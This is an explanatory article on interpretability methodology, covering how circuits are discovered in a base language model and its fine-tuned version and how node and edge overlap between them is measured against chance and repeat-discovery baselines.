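# Comparing the circuits of a base model and its fine-tuned version by node and edge overlap

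## What a circuit is and how one is found in each checkpoint

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text, for example to make it follow instructions or do arithmetic more accurately. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, and can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Researchers know much less about what changes inside the model. The tuned model may still depend on the same internal parts, with some now mattering more and others less, which is called reweighting. Or it may depend on parts and connections that previously had no role in the behaviour, which is called rewiring.

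Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewired or Gated?* that if fine-tuning only reweights a model's parts, then tools for probing or steering the base model should still work on the tuned version, without anyone having to locate the parts again.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. To study how fine-tuning changes those computations, they compare a checkpoint from before fine-tuning, the base model, with one from after it, the tuned model. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. In each checkpoint, they look for a circuit, the small set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour, and then measure how much the two circuits share. The result depends heavily on how they find the circuits.

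### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector. The vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and each layer then adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, raw scores that determine the probability of every possible next token.

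*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of how these parts connect. It calls the growing vector the residual stream. At any depth, this stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every head and MLP block takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. An early contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. The heads within a layer work independently of each other, so researchers can treat each one as a separate unit.

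This gives a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the input embedding and the output logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, so its graph has 158 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. There are so many partly because each node connects to everything downstream, and partly because a head has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine which tokens it draws from, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each earlier node therefore has three edges into each head, and 31,320 of the edges end at a head.

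The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The models of three to four billion parameters that Pandere and colleagues studied have only hundreds of nodes but between 87,000 and 390,000 edges. These counts pool all token positions, so one edge represents a connection wherever in the prompt it operates. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a finer graph, with separate edges for connections between different positions.

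### From a prompt pair to a circuit

A standard example is indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "After Mary and John met, John gave the milk to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a new name, giving "After Mary and John met, Sally gave the milk to", so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally good answers.

The researcher next needs an output measure, a single number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In this example, the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 1,000 prompts of this type, Hanna and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.80 in GPT-2 small on the clean versions and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A difference of 3.80 makes "Mary" about 45 times as probable as "John". The circuit should account for the gap between the two averages.

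Both choices affect which circuit is found. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces the correct name with a random one, the edges that score highly will be those that help the model favour the correct name over a random one, which is a different skill from telling giver and receiver apart.

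With the pair and the measure fixed, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and records every node's output. The most direct way to test an edge is then activation patching. Take the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but let $v$ receive the output that $u$ produced on the corrupted prompt, and leave every other edge alone. The patching effect is the resulting change in the output measure:

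$$\Delta(u \to v) = M(s \mid z_u \text{ becomes } z'_u \text{ on this edge}) - M(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt, $M$ is the output measure, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. If patching one edge lowers the logit difference from 3.80 to 2.80, that edge has an effect of −1, which is large compared with the near-zero effects of most edges.

The trouble is cost. Each edge needs its own run of the model, so 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small would take more than 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested it as a way of finding circuits. The idea is the first-order approximation of elementary calculus: for a small step, the change in a function is about the size of the step times the slope. In the notation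 of Hanna and colleagues, the attribution score of an edge is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

The first factor, the step, is the change in the output of $u$ when the prompt is corrupted. The second, the slope $\nabla_v L(s)$, is the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the clean prompt. The loss is the output measure with its sign reversed, $L = -M$, so an edge that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. The symbol $\top$ means that we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the clean prompt are enough to score every edge in the model.

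Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with exact patching effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. They found only a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP tended to overstate the effect by a factor of about two. EAP fails more badly when the slope at the clean prompt is zero. Suppose the output measure equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

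Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this. It measures the slope at several points between the two prompts and takes the average:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = \frac{(z'_u - z_u)^\top}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L(x_k), \qquad x_k = \frac{k}{m}\, z + \left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) z'$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. At step $k$ the model runs on $x_k$, a blend of the prompts that lies a fraction $k/m$ of the way from the corrupted one to the clean one. In the example above, with $m = 5$ and an activation that changes evenly with the blend, the activation's values at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope of the measure is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the activation's change of −2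 gives an estimated change of −0.8 in the measure, close to the true −1. (The score itself is +0.8 because its sign is reversed.) With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues settled on $m = 5$, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP but still very little compared with exact patching.

EAP-IG has become the usual choice for comparing checkpoints. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the version above did best on average across tasks and models. Surprisingly, exact patching did not always beat it. One of their measures is the average distance between a method's circuits and perfect faithfulness, over many circuit sizes. On indirect object identification in a small Qwen model, this distance was 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.49 for exact patching. They suggest that exact patching, which is slow, may have done worse because it was run on fewer prompts. They also note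 a weakness of every method that scores edges one at a time. If two edges carry the same information, patching either alone may do little, though the model needs at least one of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) refines EAP-IG by weighting the slope at each step by how far the activation actually moves there, since real activations seldom move evenly.

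One prompt pair is weak evidence about a behaviour in general, so the researcher averages each edge's score over hundreds or thousands of pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this average is an estimate from a sample, and that researchers rarely report its margin of error when they publish a circuit.

Researchers then keep the top-ranked edges as the circuit. Some keep a fixed number, such as the top 50 in Pandere and colleagues' work, and others keep a percentage. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept 5% because their arithmetic tasks were harder than those for which Hanna and colleagues had found 1 or 2% sufficient. Researchers normally rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, which keeps edges that work against the behaviour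 as well as those that support it.

The last step prunes disconnected nodes. A node that has lost all its incoming edges receives only corrupted input, and a node without outgoing edges cannot affect the answer, so pruning removes both, along with any other nodes this disconnects. On a subject–verb agreement task, Hanna and colleagues found that pruning removed all of EAP's top 100 edges, and all of its top 200, because EAP had given too low a score to the essential edge from the input embedding to the first MLP block. To avoid this, they often built circuits greedily, starting from the output logits and adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that led into a node already in the circuit. Simple ranking is still common. For example, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, takes the top edges, prunes isolated nodes and then tests what is left.

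Studies can choose which nodes to compare in different ways. A study may count the nodes attached to the selected edges, or it may rank the nodes themselves. The ranking can use a separate score for each head, as Pandere and colleagues do, or the sum of the absolute scores of all edges that touch a node, a method that *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. Two papers that report "node overlap" may therefore have compared rather different sets of nodes.

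### Testing the circuit: faithfulness

A high score for each edge does not guarantee that the edges together reproduce the behaviour. To check, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt with clean signals on the circuit's edges and corrupted ones on all the others. If the circuit is right, the output should hardly change, even though the great majority of the model's connections now carry the wrong information. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

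$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the output measure, not the number of steps in EAP-IG. $m(\text{full})$ is its value for the intact model on clean prompts, $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when every edge carries corrupted signals (an empty circuit), and $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit $C$ is clean. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, $m(\text{full})$ is 3.80 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.03. A circuit that gave a logit difference of 3.25 would have a faithfulness of (3.25 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

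The value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) note about their own circuits in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. A circuit that omits edges working against the behaviour may outperform the full model and score above 1.

Wang and colleagues use a different formula, which has no corrupted baseline. They divide the difference between the model's and the circuit's performance by the full model's performance, then subtract the result from 1. For the example above, the two formulas give nearly the same score because the baseline is close to zero, but on other tasks the scores can differ widely. On a gender-bias task, Hanna and colleagues measured a logit difference of 0.88 on clean prompts and −3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 on that task would score 0.79 by the normalised formula and 0 by Wang and colleagues'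 formula, so comparing percentages from different papers requires some care.

Many circuits may also have the same faithfulness score, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge, and Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings can produce quite different circuits. Circuits from two checkpoints can therefore both pass the faithfulness test and still differ for reasons unrelated to training.

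### The same procedure in two checkpoints

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture. If the base model has a fifth head in layer 20, so does the tuned model. Because the two checkpoints have the same nodes and edges, a researcher can run the whole procedure on each and compare the results entry by entry. Owusu and colleagues relied on this when they took the top 5% of edges from base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models. Both models in each pair had the same number of scored edges, so their circuits were the same size. A Qwen model can't be matched to a Llama model this way, because the fifth head in layer 20 of one is unrelated to the fifth head in layer 20 of the other.

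Everything else must also stay fixed between the two checkpoints. Pandere and colleagues studied how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. For example, they paired a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball with the same text about soccer. Both checkpoints received the same tokens and had the same target answer. The researchers left out the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in an instruction-tuned model's input. This makes the comparison clean, but it tests the tuned model on input unlike most of what it receives in use.

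A harder problem arises when the base model cannot do the task. Mueller and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only for a model that performs the task well. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose arithmetic problems that their base model mostly got wrong, since those are the cases in which people fine-tune in practice. Their circuits still reproduced the base model's output well, with a faithfulness of about 78% for addition and subtraction and over 80% for the other tasks. I̶t̶ 

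would be a mistake to read those figures as a sign of hidden skill, though. A faithful circuit in a failing model is a circuit for whatever the model does with the prompts, wrong answers included, and its difference from the tuned model's circuit may reflect a change of task as much as a change of mechanism.

Finally, a head with the same label in both models does not necessarily have the same function. Most heads probably keep their function, since a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, but this needs checking. Pandere and colleagues gave each head a score between +1, for a head that only promotes the answer stated in the prompt, and −1, for one that only promotes the answer in the model's memory. Most heads kept their role after instruction tuning, but in each of the three model families, two or three heads switched from mainly promoting one answer to mainly promoting the other.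 A comparison by label alone would count such a head as shared if it appeared in both lists, despite its reversed role.

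## How overlap is measured, and what chance alone produces

The base model's circuit and the tuned model's circuit are each a list of labelled parts, and the simplest comparison counts the labels that appear on both lists. Studies divide this count by different quantities to get a score between 0 and 1, so the same pair of circuits can score 0.50 on one common measure and 0.67 on another.

### Counting shared parts

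The usual choice is the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union, or IoU. For two circuits $A$ and $B$, both treated as sets of nodes or both as sets of edges, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is the number of nodes or edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits.

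For circuits of equal size, the shared fraction $s$ is easier to read. It is the share of one circuit that also appears in the other. Suppose each circuit has $k$ items and they have $t$ in common, so that $s = t/k$. Adding the two sizes counts the common items twice, so the union has $2k - t$ items, and

$$J = \frac{t}{2k - t} = \frac{s}{2 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

Owusu and colleagues report both measures in their study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull a numerical estimate towards it. In one Qwen base model, they found one circuit for misleadingly low numbers and another for misleadingly high ones. The two circuits had a shared fraction of 0.684 and a Jaccard index of 0.520, consistent with the formula (0.684 / 1.316 = 0.520). Over two thirds of each circuit was therefore shared, although the Jaccard index could be misread as meaning about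 half.

When the sets are small, the index changes in large steps. If two lists of ten heads share seven, $J$ is 7/13, or 0.54. Eight shared heads give 8/12, or 0.67, and nine give 9/11, or 0.82. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high, so two lists of ten must share at least eight heads to qualify. Their headline node overlap for Qwen is 0.60, which no single pair of ten-head lists can produce. It matches the average of two comparisons, one with eight shared heads and one with seven. The steps are smaller for larger sets. For lists of 50 edges, going from 37 shared edges to 38 raises $J$ only from 0.59 to 0.61.

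### Circuits of different sizes

Circuits have equal sizes only if the researcher fixes the size. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, set a minimum faithfulness instead. For each of ten language tasks in five models, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The average size ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects. The Jaccard index can't exceed the ratio of the smaller size to the larger, so for circuits of these two sizes it is at most 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one.

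One-way containment avoids this limit. The containment of $A$ in $B$ is $|A \cap B| / |A|$, the fraction of $A$ that also appears in $B$, and its value generally changes if the circuits are swapped. This helps when studying fine-tuning because it measures lost parts separately from new ones. Suppose the base circuit has 100 edges, the tuned circuit has 200, and they share 90. Then 90% of the base circuit remains, and 55% of the tuned circuit is new. The Jaccard index is 90/210, or 0.43. Two circuits of 150 edges that share 90 have the same index, but 40% of the base circuit is gone.

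Containment is also biased, because a large circuit contains more of any other circuit. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues, who call this measure recall, found that circuit size seemed to dominate the results.

Other researchers divide by the size of the smaller circuit, whichever it is, and call the result intersection over minimum. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports it beside the Jaccard index for operations on sequences, such as reversing and swapping. Some circuits there have a Jaccard index between 0.36 and 0.42 and an intersection over minimum of around 0.60. If $c$ is the containment of the smaller circuit in the larger, and the larger is $r$ times the size of the smaller, then

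$$J = \frac{c}{1 + r - c}$$

If the two circuits were the same size, $c = 0.60$ would give $J = 0.43$. A $J$ of 0.36 means that one circuit is about a quarter larger than the other. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses both measures and computes them separately at each token position, so an edge counts as shared only if both circuits use it at the same position in the prompt.

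### Counting by score

All these measures give the strongest edge in a circuit and the weakest the same weight. They can therefore miss reweighting altogether, because fine-tuning might change how much every edge matters without changing which edges make the list. Weighted overlap uses the attribution scores themselves. If edge $e$ has score $a_e$ in the base model and $b_e$ in the tuned model, then

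$$W = \frac{\sum_e \min(|a_e|, |b_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|a_e|, |b_e|)}$$

A circuit of four edges might have scores of 10, 9, 6 and 5 in the base model and 20, 4, 6 and 5 in the tuned model. The Jaccard index is 1 because the same four edges appear in both. The weighted overlap is the sum of the smaller scores (10 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 25) divided by the sum of the larger scores (20 + 9 + 6 + 5 = 40), or 0.625. It is below 1 because the first edge's score doubled and the second's fell by more than half, changes that don't affect the Jaccard index.

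The raw version has the serious weakness that it depends on the overall size of the scores. If fine-tuning doubled every base score, to 20, 18, 12 and 10, the smaller scores would add up to 30 and the larger to 60, and $W$ would be 0.5, though the edges' relative importance would not have changed. This could easily happen in practice, since attribution scores are in the units of the output measure, and tuned models often have larger logit differences. In the Qwen models that Owusu and colleagues studied, a misleadingly high number lowered the logit difference between the right answer and the misleading one by 2.29 on average in the base model and by 7.10 in the instruction-tuned one. If every edge score had grown in that proportion, the raw weighted overlap would be only 0.32.

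Dividing each score by the total for its own model fixes this, since both lists then sum to 1. *CoIR* (2024), a benchmark for searching computer code, does the same with word frequencies before comparing the vocabularies of two datasets. In the example, the totals are 30 and 35. After scaling, the smaller of each edge's two scores sum to 0.762 and the larger to 1.238, so the weighted overlap is about 0.615. The two sums always add up to 2, so if $m$ is the sum of the smaller scaled scores, then $W = m/(2 - m)$. This is the formula for the Jaccard index again, with the shared fraction of the total score (about 76% here) in place of the shared fraction of the edges.

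The scaled measure cannot detect a uniform strengthening of the whole circuit. This is a real change, so the two totals are worth reporting as well.

Researchers have seldom used weighted overlap on circuits. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reforming the Mechanism*, but they compared circuits for different patterns of logical reasoning in one model rather than circuits from base and tuned checkpoints. They scored edges with EAP, kept the top 5%, and measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the weighted overlap, without scaling the scores first. They then fine-tuned the model on one reasoning pattern at a time and found that the closer two patterns' circuits were, the more training on one changed accuracy on the other. This is some evidence that weighted overlap reflects something relevant to behaviour.

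Two of the three distance measures for which Lei and colleagues report this result are effectively the same. Their edit distance adds up the differences between each edge's two scores and divides by the sum of the larger scores. Since the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, this equals 1 minus the weighted overlap, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The third measure, optimal transport, treats scores as quantities to move from one circuit's edges to the other's, and weights each move by how far apart the edges are in the model. Replacing an edge with a close neighbour therefore counts as a smaller change than replacing it with a distant one.

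The closest use of weighted Jaccard similarity across checkpoints is in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which applies plain and weighted Jaccard measures to sparse features (learned units inside a model) rather than to circuits. It reports that the choice of measure made no significant difference to its conclusions. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses "weighted Jaccard similarity" to mean a moving average of ordinary Jaccard values over successive checkpoints, so its weights apply to points in training, not to edge scores.

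One reason for the lack of examples may be that attribution scores are poor estimates of effect size. Hanna and colleagues argued in 2025 that an ideal measure would test whether two circuits use the same parts to the same extent. But in their pilot experiments, score-based measures, including cosine similarity and a weighted edit distance, rated all pairs of circuits about equally similar. They attributed this to the scores, because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of their effects. The weak fit that Syed and colleagues found for EAP is consistent with this explanation. A weighted overlap of 0.6 may therefore reflect estimation error as well as reweighting.

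Absolute scores also hide changes of sign. An edge that scores +6 in the base model and −6 in the tuned model has gone from supporting the behaviour to opposing it, yet it contributes to $W$ as if its score had not changed. A biology paper, *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022), addresses this by defining separate weighted Jaccard measures for the positive and negative links in a network. A simpler check is to count sign changes. Pandere and colleagues did this for all edges in the top 50 of either checkpoint, and the sign was the same in both for 61 of 62 edges in Llama, 65 of 72 in Qwen and 60 of 65 in Gemma.

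### Comparing rankings

If the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, the two models can be compared by rank. Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Multiplying all of one model's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the ranks, so the scores don't need scaling. In the four-edge example, the base ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the tuned ranks are 1, 4, 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.4. Kendall's tau is the proportion of edge pairs that have the same order in both models minus the proportion whose order differs. Here four pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so tau is 0.33.

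Researchers usually compute these correlations over every node or edge in the model, and nearly all of those have little to do with the behaviour. With 100,000 edges, the top 50 are only 0.05% of the ranking. A high correlation may therefore mainly reflect edges that are unimportant in both models.

Rank correlation also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. A signed ranking puts heads with strong supporting effects at one end and heads with strong opposing effects at the other, while an absolute ranking puts both at the top. For the same heads, Pandere and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 with absolute scores and 0.65 to 0.84 with signed ones.

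Rank-biased overlap concentrates on the top of the list. It calculates the shared fraction of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average in which each depth counts a little less than the one before:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the shared fraction of the top $d$ items, and $p$ sets how quickly the weights decline. Pandere and colleagues chose $p = 0.9$, which puts 65% of the weight on the first ten depths and over 99% on the first 50.

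These measures can rank the same models in opposite ways. For the edges of the three model families, Kendall's tau over the full ranking was 0.70 in Qwen, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, so Qwen appeared to be the most stable by a small margin. Rank-biased overlap was 0.83 in Llama and Gemma but 0.53 in Qwen, so by that measure Qwen was clearly the least stable. Both results can be right, because tuning could have rearranged Qwen's most important edges, which are the ones that matter for a claim about a circuit, while leaving the rest in much the same order.

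### What chance produces

None of these numbers means much until one knows what unrelated circuits would score. The standard random baseline imagines drawing both circuits blindly from the model's $N$ nodes or edges. If each has $k$ items, any item in the first has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the expected number of shared items is

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

The probability of exactly $t$ shared items follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

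$$P(t) = \frac{\binom{k}{t}\binom{N-k}{k-t}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues described a more general form of this test that allows for circuits of different sizes. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an overlap at least as large as the one observed, calculated by adding the probabilities of that overlap and every larger one.

The Llama model in Pandere and colleagues' study has 672 attention heads. Two random lists of ten heads would share about 0.15 heads on average (10 × 10 / 672), and would usually share none. The probability of sharing eight or more is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. Two random sets of 50 edges from a graph of 87,000 would overlap even less, sharing 0.03 edges on average.

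Such p-values test whether the tuned model's circuit could have been chosen at random, which nobody expects because the tuned model begins as a copy of the base model. Circuits for different tasks also pass the test. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues compared edge circuits for tasks such as subject–verb agreement and recalling capital cities. The median Jaccard index was only 0.11, yet nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. Much of the overlap came from connections between MLP blocks that every task used. Beating the random baseline therefore shows only that two circuits are related. A repeat-discovery baseline, which measures the overlap between circuits found twice in one unchanged model, is a much better guide to whether fine-tuning changed anything.

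A random baseline can also be made stricter by sampling components according to their scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. They grouped similar connections, took the ten highest-scoring groups in each model and found an average Jaccard index of 0.163 on successful examples. Their baseline, which sampled groups according to their scores in each model, gave 0.155, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

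A score-weighted baseline is a strict comparison, perhaps too strict for some purposes. If the same groups score highly in both models, the models do share structure, but the baseline will reproduce part of it and make the observed overlap look less remarkable. The baseline therefore tests whether the exact top ten agree more than the general pattern of scores would predict, not whether the models have anything in common.

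Chance alone can produce a high overlap when there are few items to choose from. For example, two random sets of ten items from a pool of twelve must share at least eight, and their average Jaccard index is about 0.72. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, the Jaccard index was 0.78 to 0.80, but in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, a random baseline matched for size reached 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend that researchers always report the random baseline along with the overlap.

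Some researchers instead report the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the overlap between circuits from different discovery methods as a multiple of the 99th percentile of a random baseline. Ratios make it hard to compare nodes with edges, though. Chance overlap for edges is usually so close to zero that slight agreement can produce a large multiple, while a node overlap with a baseline of 0.5 cannot exceed twice chance.

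### Why nodes look more stable than edges

The overlap expected by chance can be far higher for nodes than for edges in the same circuits. This happens when a researcher selects edges and then counts every node they touch. One selected edge is enough to include a node, so a circuit with a small fraction of the edges can contain almost all the nodes.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two random circuits each keep 5% of the edges, and every node has 100 possible edges. A given node stays out of a circuit only if the draw misses all 100, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Each circuit therefore contains about 99.4% of the nodes. If a circuit keeps a fraction $f$ of the edges and each node has $n$ of them, the probability that a node gets in is

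$$q = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The expected shared fraction is $q$ for nodes and $f$ for edges, so the conversion from earlier gives a Jaccard index of about $q/(2 - q)$ for nodes and $f/(2 - f)$ for edges. In this example, the indices are 0.99 and 0.03. The two circuits are unrelated, but these values could be misread as showing that the model's components stayed the same while the connections between them changed.

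The gap depends on how many edges the circuits keep. With 100 possible edges per node, the values expected by chance are:

| Edges kept | Nodes included | Node Jaccard | Edge Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 87% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

A hundred edges per node is low for a real transformer. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 possible edges, incoming and outgoing combined, so a random 1% of the edges would touch about 98% of the heads. Pruning disconnected nodes lowers that percentage somewhat.

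Real circuits spread their edges less evenly than chance would, because discovery methods tend to pick many edges around the same few nodes and leave out more of the others. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched one unchanged GPT-2 model for pairs of circuits that performed the same task with as few common edges as possible. For indirect object identification, the two circuits kept 3.6% and 4.0% of the edges but only 68% and 73% of the nodes, whereas that many random edges would have reached practically all of the nodes. Their Jaccard index was 0.64 for nodes and 0.04 for edges.

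The proper baseline for node overlap uses each circuit's actual node count. Random sets containing 68% and 73% of the nodes would share 49% of all nodes and together cover 91%, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.54. Chance therefore accounts for most of the observed 0.64. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while chance would give about 46 shared edges and an index of 0.02.

One can subtract the chance value $J_0$ and rescale the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical circuits:

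$$\frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}$$

Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to agreement between human raters. Applying it here reduces the node overlap from 0.64 to 0.22 and the edge overlap from 0.04 to 0.02. The nodes still overlap more than the edges, but far less than the raw figures imply. Chen and colleagues conclude from the raw figures that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, not in which components they use. The corrected figures support only a weaker version of that claim, because they show that the circuits' components also differ considerably.

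The calculation does not apply when researchers score nodes separately and keep a short list, as Pandere and colleagues did with their top ten heads. Chance overlap is then close to zero for nodes too. But scoring nodes separately does not guarantee a low baseline. When Hanna and colleagues scored nodes directly in 2025, again requiring 85% faithfulness, the circuits included about 25% of the model on average. Two random circuits of that size would have a node Jaccard index of 0.14. Their edge circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of the edges, which gives a chance value of no more than about 0.02.

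Nodes that appear in every circuit raise the overlap further. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every one of their edge circuits, and the input and output nodes are always present. Two 30-node circuits in GPT-2 small that both include its 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output have a node Jaccard index of 14/46, or 0.30, even if they share no attention heads. Leaving out the nodes that every circuit must contain, or reporting overlap for attention heads alone, avoids this problem.

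## How much circuits differ when the model has not changed

When circuit discovery is run twice on one unchanged model, the overlap between the two circuits, called the repeat-discovery baseline, is often well below 1. The weights are the same both times, so any difference comes from the prompts and the method. If a base model and its tuned version have a Jaccard index of 0.6, and two runs on the base model alone would also give 0.6, then the index is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

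### Rediscovering circuits from new prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits differ when the model has not changed, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

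They varied the prompts in several ways. For bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated this 100 times. They also generated new datasets for the same task, and in a separate test they paraphrased the prompts. For each circuit they recorded the circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. Their averages over models and tasks were:

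| Change to the prompts | Mean edge Jaccard | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

These averages do not all cover the same cases. Subject–verb agreement had no paraphrases, and GPT-2 small's circuit for that task was a single edge that appeared every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1. For the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three rows, the means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so circuits look even less stable under bootstrap resampling than the overall average suggests.

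The gap between bootstrap resampling and new datasets is puzzling, because sampling theory predicts that two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a model's general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the kind of prompt, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But the conditions probably differed in other ways too. On indirect object identification, the base Llama model's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrap resampling but only 15% with new datasets, and resampling alone would hardly cause so large a difference.

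Instruction tuning had little effect on circuit stability under bootstrap resampling. The base and instruction-tuned Llama models had mean Jaccard indices of 0.42 and 0.33 on Greater-Than, 0.39 and 0.34 on indirect object identification, and 0.66 and 0.69 on subject–verb agreement. Each figure compares circuits from the same model, so it does not show whether the two models had similar circuits. Some differences were larger under other changes. On Greater-Than, the base and tuned models scored 0.74 and 0.51 with new datasets, and 0.64 and 0.85 with paraphrases. A comparison of two checkpoints therefore needs a baseline measured in each.

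Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tested eight combinations of model and task, and only the circuit with a single edge meets this standard.

### Very small circuits

That result is weaker evidence about large circuits than it seems. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output, so circuit size did not depend on faithfulness. Most of their Llama circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. With EAP-IG and ordinary patching, the circuits for indirect object identification had seven edges in both Llama models.

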